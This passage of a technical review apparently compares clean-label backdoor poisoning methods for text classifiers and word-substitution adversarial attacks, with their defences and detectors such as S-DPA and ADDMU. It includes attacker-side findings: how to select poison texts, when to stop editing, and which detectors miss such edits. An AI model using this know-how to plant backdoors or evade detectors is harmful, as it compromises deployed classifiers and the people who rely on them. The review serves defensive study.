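Chen and colleagues don't report how many words KALLIMA changes on average, or how many swaps the earlier stop saves. KALLIMA changed ten of 68 words (15%) in the four printed samples, but four chosen examples don't give a reliable average. Chen and colleagues also don't compare KALLIMA with a matched version that keeps editing until the label flips. Setting λ to 0.5 on SST-2 would require at least a label flip, but they don't analyse that setting as a flip goal. Their experiments compare editing with not editing, so any method of making the texts harder to classify could produce the reported gains. Testing the effect of the earlier stop would require running the same search on the same texts under both goals, then comparing the number of swaps, the quality of the text and the backdoor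 success rate.

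## Does poisoning training data need the full label flip?

A poisoned text doesn't have to be misclassified to strengthen a backdoor. When Kirci and Gursoy added triggers to texts that a surrogate model had narrowly classified correctly, the average backdoor success rate was 55%, compared with 42% for randomly chosen texts. Texts that the surrogate had narrowly misclassified did no better, averaging 53%. Texts with the lowest probability of belonging to the target class had the highest average, 68%.

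These texts were already hard. An attacker can also make texts hard by editing them until the probability drops, as KALLIMA does, or until the label flips.

### Editing until the label flips

Gupta and Krishna use the label flip as their goal in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*. They edit texts from the target class with BERT-Attack, an existing word-substitution attack, until a surrogate model built on RoBERTa gives the wrong label. They then insert a rare string of letters as a trigger and add the texts to the training data with their correct labels. In their example, changing "extravagant" to "extreme" in the positively labeled phrase "The extravagant confidence of the exiled aristocracy" makes the surrogate classify it as negative.

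The edits are meant to imitate poisoning with wrong labels. To the surrogate, an edited positive review looks like a negative one mislabelled as positive, although a human annotator would still call it positive.

Gupta and Krishna attacked BERT on three tasks: film-review sentiment (SST-2), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and spam detection (Enron). They increased the number of poisoned texts until the backdoor worked more than 99.5% of the time, then measured accuracy on ordinary texts.

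| | SST-2 | MNLI | Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned texts needed without edits | almost 3,000 | about 1,500 | more than 10,000 |
| Accuracy with no poison | 95.4% | 84.3% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy with unedited poison | 95.3% | 84.3% | 52.5% |
| Accuracy with edited poison | 95.3% | 84.4% | 99.3% |

Gupta and Krishna report that editing cut the number of poisoned texts required to as little as a fifth. On SST-2, that would be about 600 edited texts, while fewer than 300 were needed when the texts had wrong labels. They also describe the saving as an order of magnitude, and a remark in their appendix implies that about 350 edited texts were enough, so the factor is uncertain.

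The benefit of the edits is clearest on Enron. Without them, the attacker had to add so many e-mails labelled as legitimate that the classes became unbalanced and the spam filter stopped working properly, which anyone would notice.

These experiments compare flipped texts with unedited ones, so they can't show whether a smaller change would have been enough. The edits also flipped RoBERTa's predictions, not necessarily BERT's, and BERT may still have classified some of the edited texts correctly. Part of the gain could come from selection, because BERT-Attack is more likely to succeed on texts that start near the decision boundary and the attacker uses only the successes.

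### Choosing texts that are already hard

*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) uses GPT-3.5 to rewrite texts in a distinctive style, such as biblical English, which serves as the trigger. It runs the rewritten texts through a classifier trained on clean data and keeps those with the lowest probability of belonging to the target class. It applies the same selection to older attacks.

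The table shows backdoor success rates on SST-2 when 1% of the training data (69 sentences) was poisoned. The first column appears to show results without selection, though You et al. don't say so.

| Trigger | Apparently without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 19.2% | 86.1% |
| Rare string of letters | 6.9% | 9.0% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 26.6% | 51.8% |
| Biblical style, older rewriting model | 19.1% | 45.0% |
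| Biblical style, GPT-3.5 | 92.0% | 96.7% |

Selecting texts helped the fixed sentence most and barely helped the rare string. The selected texts could lie on either side of the decision boundary, so this result doesn't show whether the attacker needs misclassified texts.

Kirci and Gursoy separate the two sides. They train a surrogate, by default BERT, on the whole training set and rank the target class's texts by the probability the surrogate gives that class. They then compare random selection with three rules:

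- Minimum takes the texts with the lowest probabilities.
- Above50 discards texts below 0.5 and takes the lowest of the rest.
- Below50 discards texts above 0.5 and takes the highest of the rest.

Suppose five texts have probabilities of 0.99, 0.80, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.03, and the attacker wants one of them. Minimum picks the text at 0.03, Above50 the one at 0.55 and Below50 the one at 0.45. The attacker then adds the trigger. If adding it means rewriting the whole text, the new version may be easier or harder to classify than the one the surrogate scored. You et al. avoid this problem by scoring texts after rewriting them.

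Kirci and Gursoy poisoned 2% of the training data and tested four triggers on four victim models: BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and an LSTM, a small recurrent network. All three datasets have two classes. The averages below are calculated from their published results, and each covers the 16 combinations of trigger and victim for one dataset.

| Dataset | Random | Minimum | Above50 | Below50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
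| IMDB, full film reviews | 38% | 77% | 61% | 74% |
| SST-2, film-review sentences | 48% | 66% | 66% | 43% |
| HateSpeech, online comments | 41% | 60% | 39% | 42% |
| All 48 combinations | 42% | 68% | 55% | 53% |

Minimum had the highest success rate, alone or tied, in 24 of the 48 combinations. Nearly all of its advantage came from the three victims that resemble the surrogate. The average success rate against those three rose from 37% with random selection to 70% with Minimum, while the average against the LSTM rose only from 58% to 61%.

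The choice of surrogate could also make the attack much weaker. With a fixed sentence as the trigger and RoBERTa as the victim, Minimum achieved 90.3% on IMDB when BERT did the ranking but only 5.0% with an LSTM, about the same as random selection. Training a surrogate also requires texts from the other classes. *Wicked Oddities* raises this obstacle for attackers who hold only images of the target class.

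Some of the averages include runs in which training seems to have failed. In 15 of the 192 runs, the backdoor never worked and accuracy was either 86.0% on HateSpeech or about 50% on film reviews, as if the model had given every text the same label. Six of the 15 used random selection and only one used Minimum, so the averages exaggerate Minimum's lead over random selection. That lead shrinks from 25 percentage points to 21 when the combinations in which training seems to have failed under either rule are excluded.

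Some of the HateSpeech results also seem to be a copying error. With the sentence-structure trigger and random selection, BERT and RoBERTa each have the same success rate and accuracy on HateSpeech as on SST-2, to three decimal places.

### What happens at the decision boundary

Comparing Above50 with Below50 is the closest available test of whether poisoned texts must lie past the decision boundary. Both rules target texts with probabilities near 0.5, so the texts should be about equally hard, but the surrogate labels the Above50 texts correctly and the Below50 texts incorrectly. If crossing the boundary mattered in itself, Below50 should consistently outperform Above50.

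Poisoning training data doesn't need the full label flip. On SST-2, Above50 had a higher success rate than Below50 in all 16 combinations. On HateSpeech, Above50 had the higher rate in ten combinations and the lower rate in three, and the two tied in the other three. On IMDB, Below50 had the higher rate in 11 of 16. Excluding the five combinations in which either rule had a failed run, the average success rate was 62% for Above50 and 55% for Below50.

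Above50 may have won every comparison on SST-2 because Below50 poisoned less of the training set. Poisoning 2% of the data takes 138 sentences, or about 4% of the positive ones if the classes are equal in size. BERT misclassifies about 9% of unseen sentences but probably a far smaller share of those it was trained on. If fewer than 138 positive sentences fell below 0.5, Below50 would have used only those and poisoned less than 2% of the data. Kirci and Gursoy don't report how many did.

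Under the usual training loss, a text pushes the model towards the correct class with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that class. This strength changes smoothly with p, so the loss gives no reason to expect a jump at the boundary. The strength is 0.49 when p is 0.51, and 0.51 when p is 0.49. The table covers a wider range.

| Probability of the correct class | Push (1 − p) | Compared with a text at 0.99 |
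|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 time |
| 0.69 | 0.31 | 31 times |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 times |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 99 times |

Lowering the probability from 0.99 to 0.69 therefore gives a text most of the push it would have at the boundary, and continuing until the model is confidently wrong only doubles the push at the boundary. This is a rough guide because the victim's probabilities change as it trains, and the surrogate only estimates them. It fits the finding that texts on the correct side of the boundary can help with poisoning.

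Kirci and Gursoy instead attribute most of the advantage to texts that the surrogate misclassifies with high certainty, because Above50 and Below50 performed about equally well and Minimum did better. On IMDB, Above50 trails Minimum by an average of 16 points, which is consistent with their explanation, but Below50 trails by only three. On SST-2, Above50 does as well as Minimum. Going far past the boundary may help on some datasets, but it isn't always necessary.

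The comparison is also limited as evidence about editing, because a model could learn different things from a text that naturally scores 0.55 and one that an attacker has edited down to 0.55. The first may be ambiguous, sarcastic or badly written, whereas the second may contain a clear opinion and one odd synonym.

Choosing texts whose labels have very low probabilities carries a further risk for the attacker, because the surrogate may be right and the label wrong. In You and Lowd's labelling study, which used poison selected for its low probability, readers agreed with the given label only 18% of the time for texts rewritten with the sentence-structure trigger. The rewriting had destroyed much of the content, and selection would favour the texts that no longer fitted their labels. That attack was only nominally clean-label, and the wrong labels probably helped it succeed. The Minimum rule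 could likewise select labelling errors already in a dataset, and Kirci and Gursoy report no human check for them.

### Why success rates can't be ranked across papers

Backdoor results for rare strings on SST-2 vary widely with the setting. With 69 selected texts against RoBERTa, You and colleagues got the backdoor to work 9.0% of the time. Kirci and Gursoy used 138 texts against the same type of model and achieved 33.7% with random selection and 83.6% with Minimum. Against BERT, their figures were 93.1% and 99.5%. Kirci and Gursoy's randomly chosen texts did far better than the hard texts You and colleagues selected, but because the settings differed, this comparison doesn't show whether choosing hard texts helps.

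The same attack can succeed at different rates against different models. In You and colleagues' tests on abusive tweets, a fixed-sentence trigger worked 99.3% of the time against RoBERTa, 80.9% against BERT and 22.5% against XLNet.

Poisoning rates are also not directly comparable across these papers. Chen and colleagues state KALLIMA's rate as a share of the target class, while Kirci and Gursoy use a share of the whole training set. The papers also use different versions of SST-2. Gupta and Krishna's version has 60,614 training texts and the other two papers' version has 6,920, so 1% is about 600 texts in the first and 69 in the second.

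The papers also measure different things. Gupta and Krishna fix the success rate and count the texts needed to reach it, while the others fix the number of texts and report the success rate. Gains in success rate are hard to compare too, because they depend on how much room for improvement there was. In Kirci and Gursoy's results for rare strings on SST-2, Minimum added 50 points against RoBERTa but only six against BERT, where random selection already worked well.

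Ranking a full flip, a probability drop and selection would require an experiment that tests all three with the same trigger, victim model and number of poisoned texts. Until someone runs one, only comparisons within a single paper are informative.

### Defences and what they cost

Gupta and Krishna tested several defences on the texts they had edited to flip the label. Each cell gives accuracy on ordinary texts, followed by the backdoor success rate.

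| Defence | SST-2 | MNLI | Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% / 100% | 84.3% / 100% | 99.4% / 99.9% |
| ONION | 57.9% / 31.2% | 59.1% / 19.7% | 66.4% / 23.1% |
| Paraphrasing test texts | 87.1% / 41.6% | 81.3% / 22.3% | 95.1% / 28.4% |
| Paraphrasing training and test texts | 89.9% / 35.8% | 83.2% / 11.4% | 96.0% / 24.6% |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 88.7% / 21.4% | 46.4% / 24.4% | 96.3% / 20.1% |
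| S-DPA, few parts | 94.3% / 83.7% | 83.8% / 81.2% | 97.9% / 67.4% |
| S-DPA, many parts | 88.1% / 13.3% | 79.6% / 10.4% | 96.2% / 11.3% |

The backdoor succeeded least often against S-DPA, Gupta and Krishna's own variant of an earlier defence. The defender splits the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so each model is trained on only a fraction of the poison. The models then relabel the whole training set, and the defender trains a final classifier on their combined predictions. Accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points on SST-2 and 3.2 on Enron with 100 parts each, and by 4.7 on MNLI with 20 parts. With two to five parts, accuracy held up but the backdoor still worked most of the time.

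On SST-2, the remaining 13.3% is close to the lowest rate one could expect. A classifier with 88.1% accuracy gets 11.9% of texts wrong anyway, so if its errors are evenly split between the classes, it would label about 12% of negative texts positive even without a backdoor. The defence lowers accuracy and also requires more computation. Training one model on SST-2 took 1.5 hours, while the original defence took 13.2 hours with 20 parts, and the best results needed 100 parts.

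A simpler defense is to paraphrase texts by translating them into French and back, which tends to remove a rare string. Doing this to both training and test texts lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on SST-2, 1.1 on MNLI and 3.4 on Enron. Paraphrasing presumably protects less when the trigger is a style or a sentence structure, since a paraphrase can keep either.

The other two defences were less dependable. Classifying each text by its ten nearest neighbours worked on sentiment and spam but lowered accuracy by 37.9 points on MNLI, where the search for similar texts often returned unsuitable ones. ONION, which removes words that make a sentence less predictable, reduced accuracy by 25 to 37 points. Only three of the 100 training sentences with the highest perplexity were poisoned, so unpredictability was a poor sign of poisoning.

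The edits didn't make the poison harder to neutralize. On SST-2, S-DPA with 100 parts reduced the backdoor success rate to 13.3% for both edited and unedited poison. Paraphrasing training and test texts reduced it to 35.8% for edited poison and 35.2% for unedited poison. Gupta and Krishna used enough poison for both attacks to succeed more than 99.5% of the time without defences, which took far more poisoned texts for the unedited version.

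Defences have also been weak against poison selected for its low probability. You and colleagues tried five existing defences on their selected texts. On SST-2, the fixed-sentence backdoor succeeded 86.1% of the time with no defence and between 76.5% and 91.4% of the time with one. The defences mostly reduced accuracy on ordinary texts by no more than about two points. CUBE, the defence that groups training texts by the model's internal representations and removes the outliers, did much better on news topics, where it reduced the success rate of the biblical style from 99.9% to 17.6%.

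REACT, You and colleagues' own defence, adds texts that contain the trigger but belong to other classes, then retrains the model. With four such texts for every five poisoned ones, it lowered the fixed sentence's success rate to 22.1% without a noticeable loss of accuracy. On SST-2, however, the biblical style still worked 50.7% of the time. REACT can only repair a model that has already been compromised, because the defender must first discover the attack and identify its trigger.

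In 2025, You and Lowd tested newer defences on poison selected in the same way. They poisoned 5% of SST-2, with RoBERTa as the victim model. Besides CUBE, they tested BadActs, which pulls unusual activity inside the model back towards the normal range, and MDP, which looks for texts whose representations change abnormally when words are masked. The table gives the backdoor success rates.

| Trigger | No defence | BadActs | CUBE | MDP |
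|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 95.7% | 60.9% | 95.2% | 80.2% |
| Full style of a tweet | 95.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 37.0% |
| Informal language and slang only | 97.3% | 71.3% | 38.9% | 83.0% |
| Short, choppy sentences | 99.8% | 44.6% | 32.0% | 68.5% |

No defence worked well against all four triggers. CUBE eliminated the backdoor for the full tweet style but did almost nothing against the fixed sentence. BadActs was more consistent across triggers, but it sometimes reduced accuracy on ordinary texts by 9%, and it barely worked on a dataset of blog posts.

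You and Lowd applied selection to every attack in these tests, so the results don't show whether low-probability texts are harder to defend against than randomly chosen ones. Kirci and Gursoy compared the two kinds of poison but tested no defences.

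## How many edits does an earlier stop save, and is the result harder to detect?

An attack that stops at a probability drop instead of a label flip probably changes about 0.5 fewer words in a short text and about one fewer in a longer text. These are estimates, because the closest experiment moved the stopping point past the flip, not before it. An edited text that keeps its correct label would probably escape detectors that look for a change of label, but detectors that look for low confidence could catch it more easily.

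### Where the last swap lands

The smallest edit in a word-substitution attack is one whole word, so stopping earlier saves edits only if, after some swap, the probability has fallen by the required amount but the label has not yet flipped.

Suppose that a two-class model initially gives a text's correct label a probability of 0.99, and that every swap lowers the log-odds by the same amount. A probability drop of more than 0.2 then requires a fall of 3.27 in log-odds, a flip requires 4.60, and a flip with a probability of at least 0.9 for the wrong label requires 6.79. The table shows the number of swaps needed for each goal.

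| Fall in log-odds per swap | Drop of 0.2 | Flip | Flip with at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 10 | 14 |

With large steps, whether the milder goal saves a word depends partly on luck. Steps of 4 save one word, while steps of 5 or 3 save none. Averaged over many texts, the number of words saved is the distance between the two thresholds (here 1.32) divided by the step size, so it grows as the swaps get weaker.

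Real swaps differ in strength, and a greedy search starts with the most influential words, so its later swaps will often achieve less. If five swaps lower the log-odds by 2.0, 1.4, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.93, 0.77, 0.62, 0.52 and 0.45. The attacker reaches a drop of 0.2 after two swaps but needs all five to flip the label. An earlier stop would save the most edits on texts like this, where the attack has only weak swaps left as it nears the decision boundary.

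### How many swaps there are to save

A drop goal takes at least one swap, so it saves no swaps on a text that one swap can flip. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, measured how common such texts are. They allowed up to five synonyms at each position and checked every combination of one to four swaps on 200 test texts per dataset. For BERT, the table gives the share of texts that at least one combination could flip.

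| Texts | 1 swap | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 71.4% | 88.0% | 92.4% | 93.6% |
| Film-review sentences | 20.0% | 40.0% | 56.5% | 67.5% |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 12.7% | 25.9% | 38.5% | not tested |

Among the SNLI pairs that four swaps or fewer could flip, the average minimum was 1.31 swaps. A probability drop takes at least one swap, so an attacker with a perfect search would save at most 0.31 of a word per pair on average by stopping there. For the film-review sentences, the average minimum was 2.27 swaps, so the saving is at most 1.27 words. The saving could be larger for full reviews, since over 60% of them kept their label under every combination of three swaps.

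Attackers' searches are imperfect, and a better search can save more word changes than a milder goal is likely to. Yang, Huang and colleagues built a search called PDP (pseudo-dynamic programming) that keeps several promising versions of the text at each step instead of one, and looks ahead to choose which word position to change next. They compared it with TextFooler, using the same synonyms and allowing each method to change at most 25% of the words.

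On full film reviews with BERT, TextFooler changed 8.5% of the words and PDP changed 2.9%, even though PDP succeeded on more reviews (89.9% against 71.4%). PDP's advantage was small on short texts, where it changed 11.8% of the words in film-review sentences, compared with TextFooler's 14.0%, and 15.1% in SNLI pairs, compared with 15.8%. When a short text needs only one or two swaps, neither a better search nor an earlier stop can save many edits.

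### An estimate from how far flips overshoot

The model's confidence in the wrong label when an ordinary attack ends gives a rough idea of how much the word swaps shift its prediction. Yang, Roth and colleagues (2022), in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, measured the average of this confidence after successful attacks on BERT. With TextFooler, it was 78.4% on SST-2 sentences, which average 17 words, and 64.9% on Yelp reviews, which average 133 words. In log-odds, those averages are 1.29 and 0.61 past the decision boundary.

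If all swaps were equally strong and the last one was equally likely to land anywhere within one step past the boundary, the average overshoot would be half a step. Each step would then be about 2.6 on SST-2 and 1.2 on Yelp. A drop of 0.2 is 1.32 short of the flip, so stopping there would save about 0.5 words per SST-2 sentence (1.32/2.6) and 1.1 per Yelp review (1.32/1.2). Stopping at a drop of 0.3 would save about 0.3 and 0.7 words, respectively.

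A saving of half a word is about 3% of an SST-2 sentence, and a saving of one word is less than 1% of a Yelp review. The calculation treats all swaps as equally strong and every text as ending at the average confidence. It would underestimate the saving on texts where the search has only weak swaps left near the boundary.

That study is mainly about label smoothing, a training method that discourages extreme confidence. The usual training target gives the correct class a probability of 1. With K classes, label smoothing lowers this to 1 − α + α/K and shares the rest among the other classes. Yang, Roth and colleagues mostly set α to 0.45, so a two-class model learns to give the correct class a probability of about 0.775.

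The smoothed models were less confident but harder to attack. TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 96.4% to 88.9% on SST-2 and from 88.3% to 77.5% on news topics, with almost no change in accuracy on ordinary texts. On Yelp, the success rate of an attack that uses the model's internals fell from 93.6% to 36.2%.

Yang, Roth and colleagues also grouped texts by the model's initial confidence and plotted the share of words the attack changed in each group. In most cases, the attack had to change more words in high-confidence texts on smoothed models than on standard ones. An attack can therefore need a different number of edits on two models even when the starting probability is the same. Part of the reason may be that a probability of 0.9 is ordinary for a standard model but unusually high for a smoothed model with a target of 0.775.

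Smoothing also changes how many edits a drop goal requires. A drop of 0.3 from 0.775 leaves a probability of 0.475, which is past the point where the label flips. An attacker who used λ = 0.3 against such a model would therefore usually need at least as many edits as one who aimed for the flip.

### An attack with no stopping test

An attacker can also make a fixed number of edits without checking whether the label has changed. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced the misspelling attack DeepWordBug in this form. The attack ranks the words by importance and misspells them in that order until it reaches the edit limit.

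When the attack could change up to 30 characters per e-mail, the classifier in the spam experiment gave 90% of the adversarial e-mails the wrong label with a confidence above 0.9. The e-mails average 190 words, so the attack misspelled about 16% of the words. The same budget is enough to misspell most of the words in the news items, which average 41 words.

The high confidence has a cause specific to this attack. The classifier replaces every word outside its dictionary with the same "unknown" token, and about 70% of those tokens in the e-mails were in spam. Each misspelling therefore pushed a legitimate message towards the spam class. Gao and colleagues note that the attack works better in that direction.

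The extra edits may also help the text fool other models. In one set of tests, classifiers for news and other text fell from about 90% accuracy to between 20% and 50% on texts edited to fool a different model, though all the models were closely related recurrent networks. Maheshwary and colleagues, who restored as many original words as they could, found that their edited film reviews rarely fooled a second model. However, surplus edits have a drawback, as a spelling corrector can undo some of them. A simple corrector raised accuracy from 12.3% to 74.9% on news items with one substituted letter per word. When the attack deleted two letters from each word, accuracy with the corrector reached only 33.7%.

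### Moving the stop past the flip

Yin and colleagues came closest to testing the stopping point. They ran the same attacks with a flip goal and with a far-boundary goal, which required the wrong label to have a probability of at least 0.9, or 0.7 on SNLI. They report success rates and query counts but not how many words the attacks changed. The table shows their results for TextFooler against BERT.

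| Texts | Success: flip | Success: far boundary | Queries: flip | Queries: far boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.1% | 94.8% | 95.3 | 108.4 |
| Yelp | 93.8% | 93.7% | 475.7 | 496.0 |
| News topics | 81.4% | 77.4% | 333.5 | 365.7 |
| SNLI | 96.7% | 91.4% | 58.5 | 69.6 |

TextFooler needed 4% to 19% more queries for the stricter goal. It uses roughly one query per word to rank the words and the rest to try substitutes. If each position takes about the same number of queries, the search tried substitutes at 6% to 22% more positions. This range includes searches that flipped the label but never reached the higher probability the stricter goal requires, so the increase for successful attacks was probably smaller.

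Other attacks lost more successes under the stricter goal. BAE's success rate fell from 58.9% to 52.2% on SST-2 and from 64.0% to 51.3% on SNLI. A misspelling attack's rate fell from 74.4% to 50.9% on SNLI. A milder goal might therefore help a weak attack mainly by letting it succeed on texts that it can't flip, which wouldn't reduce the number of edits on texts that it can flip.

Yin and colleagues checked text quality by comparing ordinary and far-boundary versions of the same originals, with 50 examples from each of three attacks. Three workers rated each example from 1 to 5 for how well it kept the original meaning. The average rating fell from 3.960 to 3.900 on SST-2 and from 4.113 to 4.082 on Yelp. An automatic checker's count of grammatical errors, measured relative to the original texts, rose from 1.117 to 1.129 on SST-2 and from 1.209 to 1.233 on Yelp.

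Three printed examples show how many words can be involved:

- In a post about American football, the ordinary attack changed "rock" to "trembles" and ended at 57%. The far-boundary attack also changed "still" to "again" and reached 95%.
- In a news item about Cisco, the ordinary attack changed "company" to "firm" and ended at 63%. The far-boundary attack left "company" alone, changed three other words and reached 95%.
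- In an item about a video game awards show, both attacks changed one word, but different ones. They ended at 57% and 90%.

The second and third examples show that a far-boundary edit isn't always an ordinary edit with more words added. In the Cisco item, one of the three swaps turned an investment over "the next five years" into one over "the next five decades". That is a different claim, and an average rating can hide such a change.

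If going from the flip to a probability of 0.9 takes few extra edits, stopping short of the flip should save few too. For a two-class model, going from the flip to 0.9 is a change of 2.20 in log-odds, while going from a drop of 0.2 to the flip is a change of 1.32. But nobody knows whether word swaps are equally effective on both sides of the boundary, and the small change in ratings doesn't prove that few words changed, since a worker may give the same score to a text with one odd synonym and a text with two. Chen and colleagues did find in their poisoning experiments that larger drops made the texts less fluent.

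The attack in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) stops when a surrogate model's label changes or when the edited text is no longer similar enough to the original. The similarity limit can therefore stop the attack before a flip, regardless of how far the probability has dropped.

Obadinma and Zhu tested variants of their chatbot attacks that aimed only to lower the stated confidence. They found that a model's vulnerability to such attacks was not strongly related to whether its answer changed, but this doesn't show whether lowering confidence takes fewer edits than changing the answer.

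### Detectors that rely on low confidence

A detector is meant to identify edited texts before anyone acts on the classifier's prediction. The simplest kind flags a text when the probability of the predicted label is low. This catches ordinary attacks because they stop soon after the flip, when that probability is lower than it usually is for natural texts. Yin and colleagues found that a more elaborate detector also caught mostly examples near the decision boundary.

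Yin and colleagues compared several detectors on BERT, including their own, ADDMU, and set each one to wrongly flag at most 10% of natural texts. RDE estimates how unusual a text's internal representation is for its predicted class. The perplexity detector flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. The frequency-guided detector replaces rare words with common ones and checks whether the classifier's confidence falls. Each cell gives the share of TextFooler's examples caught with the flip goal, then with the far-boundary goal.

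| Detector | SST-2 | News topics | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 64.0% / 31.2% | 95.2% / 82.0% | 73.9% / 66.0% | 56.7% / 26.8% |
| RDE | 62.9% / 31.9% | 96.0% / 71.9% | 72.0% / 31.5% | 46.3% / 43.1% |
| Perplexity | 31.2% / 41.9% | 76.1% / 83.3% | 45.7% / 49.9% | 40.2% / 44.1% |
| Frequency-guided | 62.9% / 61.8% | 83.0% / 84.8% | 67.1% / 72.2% | 48.5% / 52.1% |
| ADDMU | 67.1% / 62.0% | 99.2% / 97.5% | 78.7% / 72.8% | 68.9% / 53.6% |

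On SST-2, the maximum-probability detector caught half as many examples when the attacker kept editing to reach a probability of 0.9. Yin and colleagues are too harsh when they call RDE and a similar distance-based detector worse than random guessing on far-boundary examples. They base this on F1 scores below 50, where F1 combines the share of edited texts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A detector that flagged 10% of all texts at random would catch 10% of the edited ones and have an F1 score of about 17, while RDE still caught 31.9% on SST-2.

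The perplexity detector, in contrast, caught more of the far-boundary examples on all four datasets. It also did so for BAE, the other word-substitution attack, though only by a tenth of a point on SNLI. The extra edits therefore seem to change the wording in a way that the grammar check barely detected. The two sets of examples came from different selections of texts, so some of the increase may have another cause. If the pattern extends to attacks that stop before the flip, their examples would be slightly harder to catch by perplexity.

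### How ADDMU uses two kinds of uncertainty

ADDMU rests on the idea that a model can give an edited text a high probability and still be easy to shake. It measures data uncertainty by hiding random words and checking whether the prediction survives. For N partly masked copies x₁, …, x_N and the originally predicted class y, it is

DU(x) = (1/N) · Σ (1 − p_y(xᵢ)).

In an invented example, swapping one word in a positive review makes a classifier give it a 0.95 probability of being negative. If masking that word drops the probability to 0.05, and a quarter of the copies have it masked, the data uncertainty is about 0.28. An actually negative review with evidence spread over many words might stay near 0.95 in every copy and have an uncertainty of 0.05.

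Model uncertainty measures how much the probabilities vary when ADDMU runs the same text through the model several times, switching off a random part of the network each time. For BERT, Yin and colleagues switched off 20% of the units in each of ten runs. They made 100 masked copies of each text, hiding between 10% and 40% of the words, except on SNLI, where they made 25 copies and hid 10%.

For each of the two measures, ADDMU finds the share of clean texts whose uncertainty is at least as high as that of the text being tested. It then multiplies the two shares, and a lower product makes the text more suspicious. If only 5% of clean texts reach the text's model uncertainty and 10% reach its data uncertainty, the product is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. A typical clean text, in the middle on both measures, has a product of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

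In the main tests on BERT, ADDMU caught 62.0% of TextFooler's far-boundary examples on SST-2, or 59.4% in a second table of the same paper. Either figure is nearly twice what the maximum-probability detector caught. The advantage was larger with BAE, where ADDMU caught 51.4% and the maximum-probability detector caught 12.8%.

The combination wasn't always best. On SNLI, model uncertainty alone caught 60.2% of TextFooler's far-boundary examples, while the combination caught 53.6%. Masking a word in a short sentence pair can change whether one sentence follows from the other, so the masked copies are less useful there. With RoBERTa on SST-2, the simple maximum-probability detector caught 55.3% and ADDMU caught 54.6%.

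ADDMU also needs over 100 runs of the model for each text in most of these tests. Yin and colleagues tuned its settings on texts they had attacked themselves, so an operator who doesn't know which attack to expect might get worse results.

The stopping point also affected how much retraining helped. TextFooler succeeded on 94.3% of SST-2 texts before the model was retrained. Adding ordinary adversarial examples to the training data lowered this to 87.2%, while adding far-boundary examples lowered it only to 90.2%. The far-boundary attack succeeded 77.1% of the time after training on far-boundary examples and 82.3% after training on ordinary ones. Training on examples that flip the label may likewise protect less against attacks that stop before a flip.

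### When the detector misses a real change of meaning

Some of the edited texts that ADDMU missed had not really fooled the classifier, because the edits had changed the sentiment for human readers too. Yin and colleagues had workers relabel the sentiment of edited texts and counted how often the new label differed from the original. The table shows the results separately for the texts that ADDMU caught and those it missed.

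| Texts and attack | Sentiment changed: caught | Sentiment changed: missed |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | 12.9% | 36.0% |
| SST-2, BAE | 13.6% | 59.7% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 21.1% | 41.1% |
| Yelp, BAE | 22.9% | 42.5% |

ADDMU missed one text in which BAE had changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen". The model's new label, negative, is correct, so a detector has no false confidence to find. If the relabelled texts were detected at the same rates as those in the main tests, the edits changed the sentiment in 21% of all TextFooler's SST-2 examples and 39% of BAE's.

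Low detection rates can therefore result from bad attacks as well as from well-disguised ones. A probability-drop goal has the same problem, because a swap that makes a review less favourable should lower the probability of "positive".

### Texts that keep their correct label

Detection experiments usually leave out edited texts whose predicted label stayed the same. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023), for instance, defines an adversarial example as an edited text whose predicted label has changed, and so do Yin and colleagues. The claims below are therefore inferred from how the detectors work.

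A detector that flags low confidence uses only the larger of a two-class model's probabilities, so it cannot distinguish a text whose correct label has fallen to 0.69 from one that has flipped to the wrong label at 0.69. TextFooler's flips on SST-2 ended at an average of 0.784, so an attack that stopped once the correct label had fallen by 0.3, from 0.99 to about 0.69, would produce a more suspicious text than an average flip. A drop of only 0.05 would be harder to detect if the resulting probability stayed above the detector's cut-off.

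ADDMU would probably flag such texts too. At a probability of 0.69, a small change in log-odds moves it about 22 times as far as at 0.99, so the predictions should vary more when ADDMU switches off parts of the network. The data uncertainty also starts higher, because 1 − p is already 0.31 before ADDMU hides any words.

Detectors that look for a change of label should miss attacks that stop before the label flips. The one in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) replaces random words with synonyms in several copies of a text, classifies the copies and takes a vote. In tests on news topics, it detected more of TextFooler's examples as the share of replaced words rose to 60%, presumably because the replacements removed the attack's word swaps. A vote that restores the original label exposes a flipped text because it differs from the model's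 answer, but it matches that answer when the label never flipped.

The results of Yang, Huang and colleagues suggest that voting works on flips because synonym combinations that fool the model are rare among random ones, even though a search finds them easily. On full film reviews with BERT, a successful attack existed for about 90% of the texts, but for about 91% of texts, more than nine in ten random combinations kept the correct label.

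The frequency-guided detector has a similar weakness. When it replaces the attacker's rare words with common ones in a flipped text, confidence in the wrong label falls. In a text that kept its label, the same replacement should raise confidence in the correct label, for example from 0.69 back towards 0.99. A detector that checks only for a fall would miss this rise, and one that measured changes in either direction would find a smaller change than in most flipped texts.

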